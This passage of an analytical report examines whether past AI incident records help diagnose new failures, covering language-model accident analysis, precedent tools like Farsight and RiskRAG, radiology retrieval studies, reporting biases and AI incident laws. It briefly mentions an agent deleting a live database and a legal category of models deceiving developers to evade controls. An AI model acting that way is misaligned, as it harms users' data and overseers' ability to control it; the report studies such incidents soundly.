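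The explanations may also have improved in ways that the labels were too broad to capture. In one of Kim and Kim's examples, a crew member entered a cabin with matches and cigarettes shortly before an explosion. The model attributed the explosion to alcohol vapour from the crew's drinking when it had no precedents, but with them it correctly identified leaked propane that the match had ignited. In another example, a ship struck something just after passing a lighthouse in calm weather. The model first suggested a structural defect in the hull, but with precedents it concluded that the crew had steered too close to a reef without checking their position. Such corrections are valuable, and some might not change the main cause group. But these two examples were selected, and if such corrections were common, the accounts should also have become closer in meaning to the tribunal's, which on average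 they barely did.

The labels are also a weak point. Kim and Kim assigned them with about 3,200 dictionary entries and text patterns, without having people check each case. When a rule picked the wrong label, the model lost credit for a right answer. Such errors would make a real improvement look smaller, but they would have to hide nearly all of it to explain a gain of 0.003.

Precedents may also have been largely unnecessary, since the model identified the main group correctly 77% of the time without any. The descriptions may already have hinted at the cause, because the tribunal wrote its reports after the inquiry. Tran and colleagues removed such hints, but Kim and Kim don't mention doing so. Precedents might help more on the day after an accident, when an investigator has a less informative description.

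Together, the figures suggest that precedents helped the model a little with detailed causes and that the judge's rating exaggerates the benefit. Precedents probably help here by showing the model what usually happens. Gas leaking into a closed cabin causes explosions more often than alcohol vapour does, and a few past cases make this clear. The same effect would mislead the model when an unusual explanation is correct.

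Some of the benefit may not depend on similarity. In the CORRECT experiments on agent logs, random cases produced a good part of the improvement. Kim and Kim compared results with and without precedents, but didn't try 40 passages from unrelated accidents. Without that test, we can't attribute the rise from 3.34 to 3.72 to the search.

### Driverless mining trucks

Seegers and colleagues study software failures in driverless mining trucks at Volvo Autonomous Solutions. They argue that cloud engineers can draw on thousands of similar outages, but that truck failures are "too varied and rare to solve by retrieving past tickets".

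This is a judgement by people who know the system, and they didn't test it. It is reasonable and probably applies to public AI incidents too, because those are at least as varied.

Failures that look different can have related causes. Seegers and colleagues chose 12 past incidents to be as varied as possible, but at least three involved the same class of defect, in how the software tracks the state of a task. Two made a truck stall, and the third let a truck bypass a rollover safeguard. In one rollover test, the truck stopped because it was tilting too far. When someone restarted it remotely, the software created a new safety check that reported a safe angle until a timer ran out, and the truck finished dumping its load before then. A search for similar tickets would probably not connect this incident with a stalled truck, but a search by cause might if someone had recorded the causes in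 comparable terms.

Seegers and colleagues relied on evidence from the new failure instead. Their system condenses the truck's recording into a timeline, and several AI agents analyse the timeline separately with different methods. A hypothesis ranks higher if more than one agent arrives at it. The system included the faulty file among its top three hypotheses in 10 of the 12 incidents, compared with 8 for a single agent using the same model and tools. With only 12 incidents, a difference of two could be due to chance. The system cost a median of $8.69 per incident, while the single agent cost $0.94.

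Here too, finding the right area was easier than explaining the failure. One expert accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine incidents, but a second, stricter expert did so in only four. In three incidents, the system named the right file or module but neither expert accepted its explanation. An AI incident analyst should therefore be careful with scores based on broad categories, since a program can assign the right category for the wrong reason.

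The most useful part of the system for a precedent search is how it handles theories about the cause. The person who files a ticket often includes one, which can be right or badly wrong. Seegers and colleagues remove the theory from the description that most of the agents receive and give it to a single agent, which looks for evidence for and against it.

In one incident, a truck on a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a drop, and in some repeated runs drove onto it. The reporter blamed the speed control. The single agent followed this theory in all three of its hypotheses and missed the defect. In the larger system, an agent that hadn't seen the theory found that briefly exceeding the speed limit had switched off the truck's search for dangerous terrain. That hypothesis ranked only third because no other agent had found it. In another incident, the agent that received the reporter's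 theory was the only one whose explanation got full marks from both experts, so discarding the theory would have been a mistake.

An analyst could likewise give the cause of a precedent to one person or program to test, while the others investigate without seeing it.

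## What people gain from being shown past cases

Most of the experiments on agent logs, cloud outages and maritime accidents gave past cases to language models. Studies that show past cases to people measure foresight (whether someone building or choosing an AI system can name more of the harms it might cause) or diagnosis (whether someone facing a failure can find its cause). Researchers have shown AIID incidents to developers, designers and students, but they measured foresight and general awareness, not diagnosis. The closest evidence on diagnosis comes from radiologists who look up similar scans.

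A past incident, such as the arrest in incident 72, can serve as a warning even if nobody knows what caused it. Diagnosis depends on knowing the cause, so good results for foresight are weak evidence that past incidents help with diagnosis.

### How two tools choose the incidents

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, present a tool for people who build AI applications by writing prompts for a language model. It runs inside the program where they write. Each time someone runs a prompt, Farsight does the following:

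1. It turns the prompt into an embedding and compares this with the embeddings of more than 3,000 AIID reports.
2. It labels each report as irrelevant, remotely relevant or moderately relevant, using similarity thresholds of 0.69 and 0.75.
3. It displays the number of remotely relevant reports in an orange circle and the number of moderately relevant ones in a red circle, as a rough sign of the application's risk.
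4. If the user clicks on the warning, it lists the headlines of up to 30 of the closest reports, alongside possible uses and harms that a language model has generated.

Wang and colleagues set the thresholds by taking 1,000 prompts from people building real applications and finding the AIID report closest to each. Of these best matches, 20% scored below 0.69 and 70% scored below 0.75. So about 80% of the prompts must have had at least one report that counted as relevant, and about 30% at least one that counted as moderately relevant. These percentages result from the choice of thresholds, so they don't measure how many of the applications were dangerous.

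Counting matches is also a problem because Farsight compares prompts with reports rather than incidents. A prompt for a translation app could match all 26 reports on the arrest in incident 72 and look riskier than a prompt that matches ten incidents with one report each.

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) starts from an AI model instead of a prompt. Developers often publish a model with a model card, a document that describes what the model does and should also cover its risks. The researchers collected more than 450,000 cards from Hugging Face, but only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections duplicated another card's. The tool searches the 2,672 cards that remained, along with 649 AIID incidents.

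RiskRAG uses embeddings of the model's description to retrieve similar model cards and incidents. GPT-4o then rewrites their contents as a list of risks, matches the risks to example uses, and adds ways to reduce them. Risks that have led to an incident move up the list. For example, if leaking personal data came from an incident record and repeating biases in the training data came only from a model card, RiskRAG ranks the leak higher. The ranking therefore depends on what journalists covered, and a common harm that rarely makes the news doesn't move up.

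Many incident records don't name the model involved, so RiskRAG links them to any model that performs the same task. For example, Incident 642, in which ChatGPT gave users nonsensical answers, counts as a warning for other text generators too. Matching by task is reasonable for listing possible harms, but it would be a poor basis for diagnosis because two text generators can produce nonsense for unrelated reasons.

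### Do people foresee more harms?

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 Google employees who had experience writing prompts. Each participant first listed possible harms from an email summariser, without help. They then used one of three aids to think about a program that detects toxic text. Finally, they listed possible harms from an article summariser, again without help.

The aids were the full version of Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, and a written guide that combined two existing resources for imagining harms. Fourteen people used each aid at this stage:

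| Aid | AIID incidents | AI-generated uses and harms | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farsight | Yes | Yes, with an interactive diagram | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | Yes | Yes | +3.00 |
| Written guide | No | No | −0.14 |

Both versions of Farsight produced a statistically significant increase in the number of harms people listed. Practice alone probably doesn't explain the increase, because the people who used the written guide had the same practice and didn't improve. But a panel of seven raters judged that the average harm was no more likely or severe than before. Their judgements are weak evidence either way, because they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa around 0.1).

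The study didn't isolate the effect of the incidents, because both versions of Farsight displayed them together with AI-generated uses and harms, and the written guide had neither. Comparing Farsight with Farsight Lite only tests the interactive diagram. Measuring what the incidents contributed would have required a version of Farsight without them.

The participants' comments suggest that the incidents were not the main reason for the improvement. Users of both versions rated the incident panel lower than the other features. For a maths tutor, the panel returned articles about chatbots that made things up, which some participants considered too general. Others didn't want to spend time reading news articles. Many said they had learned to imagine who would use a feature and for what, or to consider intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses separately, which is how the AI-generated part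 of Farsight is organised.

An earlier design study with 10 people had similar results. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the helpfulness of AI-generated use cases at 4.1 on average, related incidents at 3.3 and the latest incidents at 2.4. The gap between related and latest incidents suggests that people want incidents that match their own application, although ten people's opinions of early designs can't show that matching helps them foresee harms. When the researchers asked participants what would help them envision harms, several mentioned real examples, so they may have liked the idea of seeing past incidents more than the design they were rating.

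Even a relevant incident may not help if the reader misses the connection. For the toxic text detector, Farsight often showed a report about bias in software that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Two participants quickly saw that a toxicity detector could have the same bias, while two others overlooked the report. The structural match would have been easier to notice if the panel had explained in a sentence what the two systems had in common.

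Farsight also changed where people started when thinking about possible harms. Before using an aid, most participants began with ways the feature could fail, such as an incorrect summary or insecure data storage. Afterwards, more of them began with the people who might use it. This change broadens the range of harms participants consider, but an investigator already knows the harm and has to work back to the fault. The evaluation gives no reason to expect that Farsight would help with that.

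### Better reports, with the same incident in both conditions

Rao and colleagues first compared RiskRAG's reports with the risk sections of ordinary model cards. They asked 50 developers to write an email to a manager requesting approval to use a language model in hiring. Each developer also rated both kinds of report from 1 to 5. RiskRAG's reports scored 4.46 for covering a wide range of risks and 4.08 for offering clear ways to reduce them. The ordinary cards scored 3.40 and 3.08. About 74% of the developers preferred RiskRAG's reports.

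RiskRAG scored 4.27 and the ordinary cards 4.04 on whether a report suited the hiring task, the question most relevant to retrieval. That difference wasn't statistically significant, though the developers clearly valued RiskRAG's additional content and advice.

The second study involved 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. Each chose between two AI models for a job at a media organisation, either describing photographs or transcribing speech. They explained their choice, read a risk report and a short account of a related incident, and could then change their minds. Everyone did this twice, once with a RiskRAG report and once with the risk sections of ordinary model cards.

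With RiskRAG, developers and designers identified more risks and explained the trade-offs better. Developers also proposed more ways to reduce the risks. The media professionals' explanations improved too, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Three of the researchers scored the explanations, and their scores agreed closely.

The incident accounts can't explain this improvement, because participants read one in both conditions. The account for the photographs described software that labelled a Black couple as gorillas, and the one for the transcription task described a model that invented violent language, particularly during long pauses. RiskRAG also used incidents to write its reports, but these reports differed from the ordinary cards in other ways. They drew on many model cards, offered more advice and presented the risks in a heatmap, which many participants liked. Nobody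 can tell how much the incidents contributed without testing a version of RiskRAG that leaves them out.

Developers and media professionals became less confident in their choice of model after reading the reports. Rao and colleagues observed a larger drop with RiskRAG and attribute it partly to concrete examples of harm. But the difference between the two kinds of report wasn't statistically significant, and participants in both conditions had also read about a real incident. Reading about that incident, or any list of risks, could have made them more cautious.

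It's also unclear whether the extra caution led to better decisions. The researchers chose pairs of models with comparable strengths and risks, so neither model was the right answer. This made it easier to study how people argued for their choice, but the study can't show whether RiskRAG helps anyone choose a safer model.

### Browsing incidents without a search

Past incidents can also affect people who haven't searched for anything in particular. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness*, introduced the AIID to a graduate class on the ethics of AI. Each student received a page number, browsed the ten incidents on that page and chose one to examine. Teams of four then looked for an incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it.

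Of the 36 students who took part, 30 completed questionnaires before and after the class. Two thirds said the database had made them more motivated to take the course, and nobody reported a decrease. After the class, more students chose safety or accountability as the most urgent value for AI developers to address, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency.

The study had no control group, so another activity on AI harms might have had the same effect. Two of the three researchers also taught the course, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced the students' answers. Still, several students wrote that some of the incidents had surprised them, which is direct but modest evidence that they learned something.

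Past incidents made these students more aware of AI harms, even though no program had matched the incidents to their projects. Similarly, random failure summaries helped somewhat in the CORRECT experiments on agent logs. If a tool like Farsight makes developers more aware of harms, a few vivid incidents chosen at random might have some of the same effect.

What people learn also depends on which incidents a database contains. Feffer and colleagues suspect that students turned towards safety because they had seen so many failures such as self-driving car accidents. Background seems to matter too. After the class, five of the ten students with previous training in AI ethics chose accountability as the most urgent value, compared with one of the twenty without that training. The numbers are small, but an analyst and a lawyer could also draw different priorities from the same records.

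The exercise wasn't designed to teach diagnosis. Students noted who was responsible for the incident, who was harmed and what anyone had done about it, but the worksheet had no question about why the system had failed. A teacher who wanted to train investigators could add one and have students underline the evidence for their answers. It would also be useful for students to see that many AIID reports contain little such evidence.

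### Radiologists and similar scans

Radiologists can use content-based image retrieval, a tool much like the one an incident analyst would want. It takes a scan, or part of one, and finds others that look similar. *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system on the interpretation* explains that a doctor can use it without first putting the abnormality into words, and that some systems can also narrow the search with other information about the patient. *Mind the gap*, an article on image retrieval in radiology, says the results can help doctors by providing "precedents with known outcomes", especially for rare or complex conditions.

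In a reader study, doctors interpret scans with and without such a tool. *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* measured how long they took to read MRI scans of masses in and around the eye. The table gives average times in seconds:

| Readers or cases | Usual reference tools | Retrieval only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 334 | 236 | 396 |
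| Residents (doctors in training) | 417 | 276 | 441 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 208 | 228 | 205 |
| Senior radiologists | 273 | 195 | 360 |
| Easy cases | 202 | 158 | 260 |
| Hard cases | 357 | 271 | 462 |
| Hardest cases | 464 | 364 | 428 |

Compared with doctors who used only their usual reference tools, those who used only the retrieval tool were 29% faster, and those who used both were 19% slower. The second comparison is more relevant to incident analysis because a precedent can't replace the logs or technical documents. Searching for precedents therefore adds to the analyst's work unless it helps them decide where to look.

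Some of the extra time may be due to harder cases, since a doctor who can't reach a diagnosis with one tool may try the other. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because using both tools also took longer when the study compared only easy cases or only hard ones. The difference disappeared among the hardest cases.

Residents saved the most time with retrieval alone, at 141 seconds per case. The changes for board-certified and senior radiologists were not statistically significant. Residents probably have more to look up, and a new incident analyst may likewise gain more than one who remembers hundreds of failures. But the people who save the most time may also be the least able to recognise a bad precedent. In Novick's study of mathematicians, experts were quicker than novices to reject a misleading earlier problem.

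Another study shows why such savings can be deceptive. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, radiologists read CT scans of interstitial lung diseases, a group of conditions that affect the tissue around the air sacs. One arm of the study had no retrieval tool in its first session and had to use one in its second. In the other arm, the tool was optional both times. These are the median times per case, in seconds:

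| Arm and session | Retrieval | Reading the images | Looking things up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First arm, first session | None | 104 | 31 | 166 |
| First arm, second session | Mandatory | 54 | 81 | 145 |
| Second arm, first session | Optional | 88.5 | 55.5 | 159 |
| Second arm, second session | Optional | 70 | 31.5 | 102.5 |

In the first arm, introducing the tool reduced the total by 21 seconds, which was not statistically significant. The second arm became 56.5 seconds faster even though its access to the tool hadn't changed. Practice is a likely reason. A company whose investigations became faster after it introduced a precedent search could easily credit the search for an improvement that would have happened anyway.

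In the first arm, the doctors also spent about half as long on the patient's own images once they had to use the tool. Practice may explain part of this drop, since reading time also fell in the second arm. But doctors who spend less time on the new case and more on old ones have less chance to notice a detail that doesn't fit the precedent. This is another reason for an incident analyst to examine the new failure before searching for past ones.

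Reading times can't show whether retrieval led to the right diagnosis. A doctor who anchors on a misleading match may finish sooner because they stop looking too early, and a correct match might take longer if it prompts the doctor to check something they would have missed. Faster reading is therefore a gain only if accuracy doesn't fall, so a study of incident analysts would have to measure both speed and accuracy.

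Retrieval tools can also help in ways that have little to do with the past cases. Some systems supply teaching material about a condition along with the similar scans. If a resident then makes a better diagnosis, the explanation of the disease may be the reason. If an AI incident tool added technical notes to its results, it would likewise be unclear whether the notes or the past incidents had helped, and good notes might be cheaper to produce than a good search tool.

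### What carries over to AI incidents

The lessons about time and attention probably carry over to AI incidents, because they concern how people divide their effort between a new case and old ones. Even excellent medical results on accuracy would carry over less well, because radiologists have better evidence to search with.

A medical scan records physical effects of a disease, so visual similarity between two scans can be a clue that they share a cause. A news report contains what a journalist knew and chose to include. Two reports may read alike because both reporters interviewed an angry customer, though the customers were upset by different faults. Comparing logs from two failures is more like comparing scans than comparing news reports.

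Past medical cases can also come with a confirmed diagnosis, for instance from a biopsy. Most public AI incidents have only an inferred cause, which limits how much even a perfect search could help. Suppose a search always returns an incident with the same true cause as the new failure, and the analyst adopts the cause given in its record. The analyst will then be right only as often as the records are, whether that is 95% of the time or 60%.

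Radiologists also choose mostly among known diseases, and textbooks describe how these usually look. AI systems, however, change quickly, and a new kind of agent can fail in a way no record describes. The closest past incident may then have a different cause even if its record is accurate, so an analyst should always keep "none of these" among the possible explanations.

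## What incident records leave out

A search can return only the failures that somebody recorded, and public databases capture a small part of the harm AI systems cause. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel. A failure enters the database only if someone notices it, someone who knows about it discloses it, someone reports it, and the report fits the database's rules.

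A failure has to pass all four filters to be recorded. If each filter passed one in three of the failures that reached it, only 1 in 81 would end up as a record. Nobody knows the real shares. They differ between kinds of failure, so the records are not a representative sample of what went wrong.

### Four filters

A search is more likely to find precedents for sudden failures than for slow ones. People are much more likely to notice a robot that smashes a bus shelter than a credit-scoring model that penalises everyone in certain postcodes, which is Mengesha and colleagues' example of a harm that may never reach a database. No single applicant can see the pattern, and the lender may replace the model before anyone describes it. Even when people notice a harm, they may not realise that an AI system was involved. Companies' own monitoring has gaps too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative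 AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

People who notice a failure may choose not to report it. Kornilova and colleagues point out that organisations often keep details of their AI use confidential for competitive, legal or security reasons. Kumar and colleagues warn that companies with mature disclosure programmes become more visible in AIR. A search could therefore return many precedents from an open company and none from a secretive one whose products fail more often. People also seldom report safeguards that worked, so an analyst who finds ten cases in which an approval step failed can't tell how often such steps succeed.

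The account then has to reach the database. Mengesha and colleagues counted the submissions to the AIID and found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866, or 84%. Most contributors seem to submit articles they happen to come across, so search results depend partly on what a small group reads. Kumar and colleagues searched in English for AIR, so it could easily be missing a failure that only the Korean press covered.

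Each collection has rules about what to include. AIR excludes deepfakes, audits of bias in a model's output, and non-generative systems that decide who is eligible for something. An analyst who searches it for a biased benefits algorithm will find nothing, however common such algorithms are. Other rules can make one event look like several. The OECD's software processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so it may list a newspaper's follow-up a month later as a new event. An analyst could mistake the second entry for a separate, earlier incident with a similar cause.

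### How disclosure shapes AIR

AIR records how each event became public, which makes the effect of disclosure easy to see:

| How the event became public | Records | Real harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All | 487 | 184 | 38% |

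In a responsible disclosure, someone finds a weakness in a product and tells the company so it can fix the problem. People who do this usually avoid hurting anyone, which probably explains why only 2 of the 199 records involve real harm. Records of safety failures probably have the opposite bias, because a user may complain publicly if an agent deletes a live database but say nothing if they stop it in time. The 95% figure therefore doesn't mean 95% of agents' mistakes cause harm.

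The overall figure of 38% depends on how many records of each kind the curators found, so it can change even when agents are no more or less dangerous. If the curators had found another 199 responsible disclosures, again with two cases of harm, the share would have fallen to 27%. If they had left out the responsible disclosures and research demonstrations, it would have been 89%.

The same effect can create a pattern where there may be none. Among the 336 AIR records in which a generative AI system acted, 8% of those about assistants involved real harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. This gap may come from how the incidents were disclosed, since 92% of the assistant records came from responsible disclosures and research demonstrations, compared with 44% of the records on fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the whole registry so that every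 level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure types, the shares became 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. The reweighted figures are rough because some of the groups contain only one or two records. Autonomy may still make agents more harmful, but the AIR records aren't enough to tell.

A single publisher can also strongly influence the records. One independent security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Without the ten largest sources, the share with real harm would rise from 24% to 40%. An analyst who searches AIR for attacks on assistants may therefore be seeing what a few researchers chose to test. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could have affected what they collected and how they labelled it.

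### Why the number of matches isn't a failure rate

Suppose an analyst wants to know which of two translation tools is more dangerous. One translates posts on a social network and the other translates documents for immigration offices:

| | Social network | Immigration offices |
|---|---|---|
| Translations | 100 million | 1 million |
| Serious errors per million | 1 | 20 |
| Serious errors | 100 | 20 |
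| Share of errors that reach the database | 10% | 5% |
| Records | 10 | 1 |

The immigration tool makes serious errors 20 times as often but has a tenth as many records. The number of records is the product of three things:

records = uses × failure rate × share recorded

An analyst can't work out failure rates from incident records alone. With usage figures, the analyst could see that the immigration tool has ten times as many records per million translations as the social network's tool. The true difference in failure rates is twice as large, because journalists write more about the social network, so more of its failures are recorded.

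Self-driving vehicles are a rare case where all three quantities are at least roughly known. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes, so the share recorded should be high and fairly stable. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 crash reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimate that these vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reports almost doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. They extrapolated the 2025 mileage, partly from milestones that the operator Waymo announced, but the rate still fell unless the true mileage was below about 108 million.

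Most AI systems have no such regulator. Mengesha and colleagues also looked at chatbots that encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The AIID had 2 matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. From OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use, they estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024, with bad chatbot responses in 2.4 million of them, and about 12 million in 2025, with bad responses in 4 million. The number of matching incidents rose sixfold, while the estimated share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about a third.

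These estimates are much weaker than the ones for vehicles because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. The 12 matches are also a mixed group that includes three safety tests and three accounts of general patterns. Still, the analysis shows how far apart the two trends could be and how little of the problem the database contains, with a dozen records in a year when millions of conversations may have gone wrong.

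### What an empty search means

Kornilova and colleagues warn users of their matching method that the absence of a matching incident is not evidence that there is no risk. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that each failure has a 1 in 81 chance of becoming a record, as in the example above, and that these chances are independent. If a type of system has already failed *n* times, the probability that a perfect search finds nothing is:

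P(no records) = (80/81)ⁿ

The analyst would have a 54% chance of finding no precedent after 50 failures, and a 94% chance after five.

A new kind of system may have failed only a few times because few people use it yet, and those who do may not recognise a failure when they see one. But its owners need precedents most at this stage, because they have had little time to find its faults themselves. When Replit's agent deleted a live database, for instance, the closest cases involving other coding agents hadn't happened yet.

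Research demonstrations can partly fill this gap. Researchers can stage an attack on a new product before a real one harms anyone, so their reports may be the only precedents available in the first months. The analyst can also search for older systems that had the same permissions or the same kind of supervision. If neither approach turns up a precedent, the analyst should conclude "no precedent found in these collections" and list the collections and search terms, because a reader could take "no known incidents" as reassurance.

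### Records without a cause

A failure can pass all four filters and still have no explanation in its record. Journalists rarely see the logs, and a company that later finds the cause may not publish it. Cause labels can't supply the missing explanation, because annotators work from the same reports and have labelled only part of the database.

Sometimes the evidence no longer exists. Sidhu and colleagues note that companies may be unable to monitor everything users give a model as context, and that the memory systems of current AI agents may not let an investigator trace what happened. Investigators also need organisational records, such as who approved a change and which safeguards the company had documented. A news report is even less likely to include these records than to include a technical explanation.

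Records of accidents are more likely to lack a cause than records of staged attacks, which usually come with a full explanation. Responsible disclosures and research demonstrations make up 59% of AIR. When an agent fails without an attacker, even its developer may struggle to explain why. A search by cause will therefore tend to favour deliberate attacks, because their records contain more detail to match. An analyst who finds five attacks and no accidents shouldn't conclude that the new failure was an attack. This is another reason to search the accidents separately and to read the ones with no stated cause.

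### What companies have to report

Governments could fill some of these gaps by making companies report their failures. The EU and three US states have adopted laws that do this for AI incidents, but few qualify, and outsiders will see very little of what companies report.

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Companies don't have to report near misses. The European Commission's draft template includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and companies can leave the definitive root cause for a final report. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce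 uninformative answers. Still, a final report with a confirmed root cause would be a far better precedent than most news articles.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. A "critical safety incident" has to involve one of four things:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
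- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The Replit deletion would probably not have qualified, since nobody was hurt.

The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident (for example, that someone died), a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer can also explain why the model failed, either in the original report or in an amended one, but doesn't have to.

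New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition and requires reports to contain the same four items, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. These requirements make sense because legislators wanted timely reports to keep public authorities informed of ongoing and emerging risks, as they wrote in the amended act published by the New York State Senate. Officials can often decide whether the public is in danger before anyone knows the cause.

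Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law based largely on the other two, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The Illinois General Assembly's text, like California's, begins its definition of a critical safety incident with model weights. Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, and auditors might learn about causes that never appear in an incident report.

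| Law | Deadline for reporting | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
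| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | 72 hours | State emergency agency and Attorney General |

The New York details come from Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the Illinois details come from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

An outside analyst can't expect to search these reports. Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU authorities have no duty to combine the reports they receive or share them with the public. California exempts its reports from public records requests. Officials can pass them to the Legislature and the Governor, but even those copies may be redacted to protect trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025).

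California will also produce a yearly summary of the incidents, with the first due on 1 January 2027 under State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law requires the information to be anonymous and aggregated, so a summary might show that developers lost control of a model twice in a year but not how each case unfolded, which an analyst needs to know.

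New York may be somewhat more open. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says the act gives wider access to incident reports than California's law, although Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to make the reports public. Illinois exempts specified information from freedom-of-information requests, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

### Confidentiality and publication

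There are good reasons to keep a report confidential, at least at first. A detailed account of how someone broke into a system could help others do the same before the company repairs it. Logs may contain users' private conversations, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised data. Early reports can also be wrong. A developer with 72 hours to file may have only a first guess at the cause, which could spread to other records.

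Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. California's law requires them to report critical safety incidents but not to explain the cause. A developer who expects the report to appear in the press or in court has a strong reason to write as little as possible.

The main argument for publication is that other companies can't learn from reports they never see. OpenAI's public disclosure prompted the review in which Anthropic found its own models' intrusions. If OpenAI had instead sent a confidential report to a state office, Anthropic might not have looked. Publication also lets outsiders check a company's explanation, which matters when only that company has the logs.

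NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then publishes many of the reports in a searchable database, so a pilot can read how a near miss happened without learning who was flying. California's yearly summary will also hide identities, but it will combine incidents, so readers won't be able to see how each one happened.

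Even with better reporting, analysts couldn't calculate failure rates from incident reports alone. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA merges several reports of one event into a single incident, but warns that its reports can't be used to measure how often incidents happen or establish a stable trend. A similar system for AI would give analysts better precedents, but they would still need separate data on how much AI systems are used.

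AI incident reports would be harder to anonymize than aviation reports. Removing an airline's name works because many airlines fly similar aircraft, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a description of an unusual model could identify its developer. Delaying publication might work better. An authority could keep a report confidential while the developer investigates and repairs the fault, then publish the description and the confirmed cause. Some reports would have to stay secret for longer, but probably not those about configuration errors that the developer has already corrected.

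## Testing a precedent search

An organisation that plans to rely on a precedent search should test whether the search finds incidents with the same cause as the new failure, and whether those incidents lead to better diagnoses. A search could find such incidents without improving diagnoses, for instance because analysts misread them or would have found the cause anyway.

### Lessons from legal case retrieval

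Lawyers also search for precedents, and researchers have built large tests of programs that help them. The Competition on Legal Information Extraction and Entailment (COLIEE) uses Canadian court decisions. The organisers remove the citations from a decision, and programs have to identify which earlier cases the judge cited. The answer key takes little work to make because judges have already written it, as editors had for Russo and colleagues' test of report linking. But a judge doesn't cite every useful case. Sekiguchi and Yoshioka's *法的判例検索における書誌結合を用いた評価指標の提案* proposes giving programs credit for finding cases that cite a right answer, since those cases would lead a reader to it.

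*NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (Ngo, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the program that won in 2026 with an F1 of 0.422, compared with 0.335 for the 2025 winner. About 42% of the cases the program returned were right, and it found about 42% of the right ones. Finding precedents is therefore still difficult, even with full court decisions to search.

A team's own tests can also greatly overestimate how well its search works. *ABAI at COLIEE 2026 Task 1* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.311 in the team's own tests but 0.177 in the official one. The team first attributed the drop to three causes, including a change in cases over time, but couldn't reproduce any of them on its own data. The team now mainly suspects that the drop occurred because the official collection was smaller and had a different mix of cases. An organisation should test its search on the collection its analysts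 will use, with some failures that nobody has used for tuning.

Chinese judgments don't contain such citations, so *LeCaRDv2* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2023) used relevance judgments from 41 criminal law experts, three for each candidate case. The experts considered separately whether two cases had similar circumstances and whether they shared the legal elements that define the crime. This resembles the distinction between an AI system's goal and the cause of its failure.

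Agreement on overall relevance was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.519. *STARD* (2024), which matched questions from the public to Chinese statutes, reported a similar kappa of 0.531. Experts on AI incidents may well agree less, because many incident records don't state a cause.

### Collecting judgements by cause

AI incidents have no citations to borrow, so an organisation has to create its own answer key:

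1. Choose past failures whose causes investigators have established, and describe each using only what people knew when they began investigating. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Diviner*, warn that a full post-mortem can give away the answer.
2. Run several kinds of search and combine their top results. Li and colleagues pooled results from word matching, embeddings and shared law articles. *RiskNet* (2026) similarly pools the top 150 reports from each of two searches when looking for reports on the same AI incident. If experts judged only one method's results, they would never see the good precedents it missed.
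3. Remove every case that wasn't public before the new failure.
4. Shuffle the candidates and hide which method found them. Li and colleagues shuffled theirs so that experts wouldn't favour cases near the top of a list.
5. Have at least two experts independently mark whether each candidate is the same event, has the same goal and has the same cause. They need a "can't tell" option, and the organisation should calculate kappa for each mark separately.

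Suppose Coco had established that its robot's sensors missed the glass. The marks might look like this:

| Candidate | Same event? | Same goal? | Same cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
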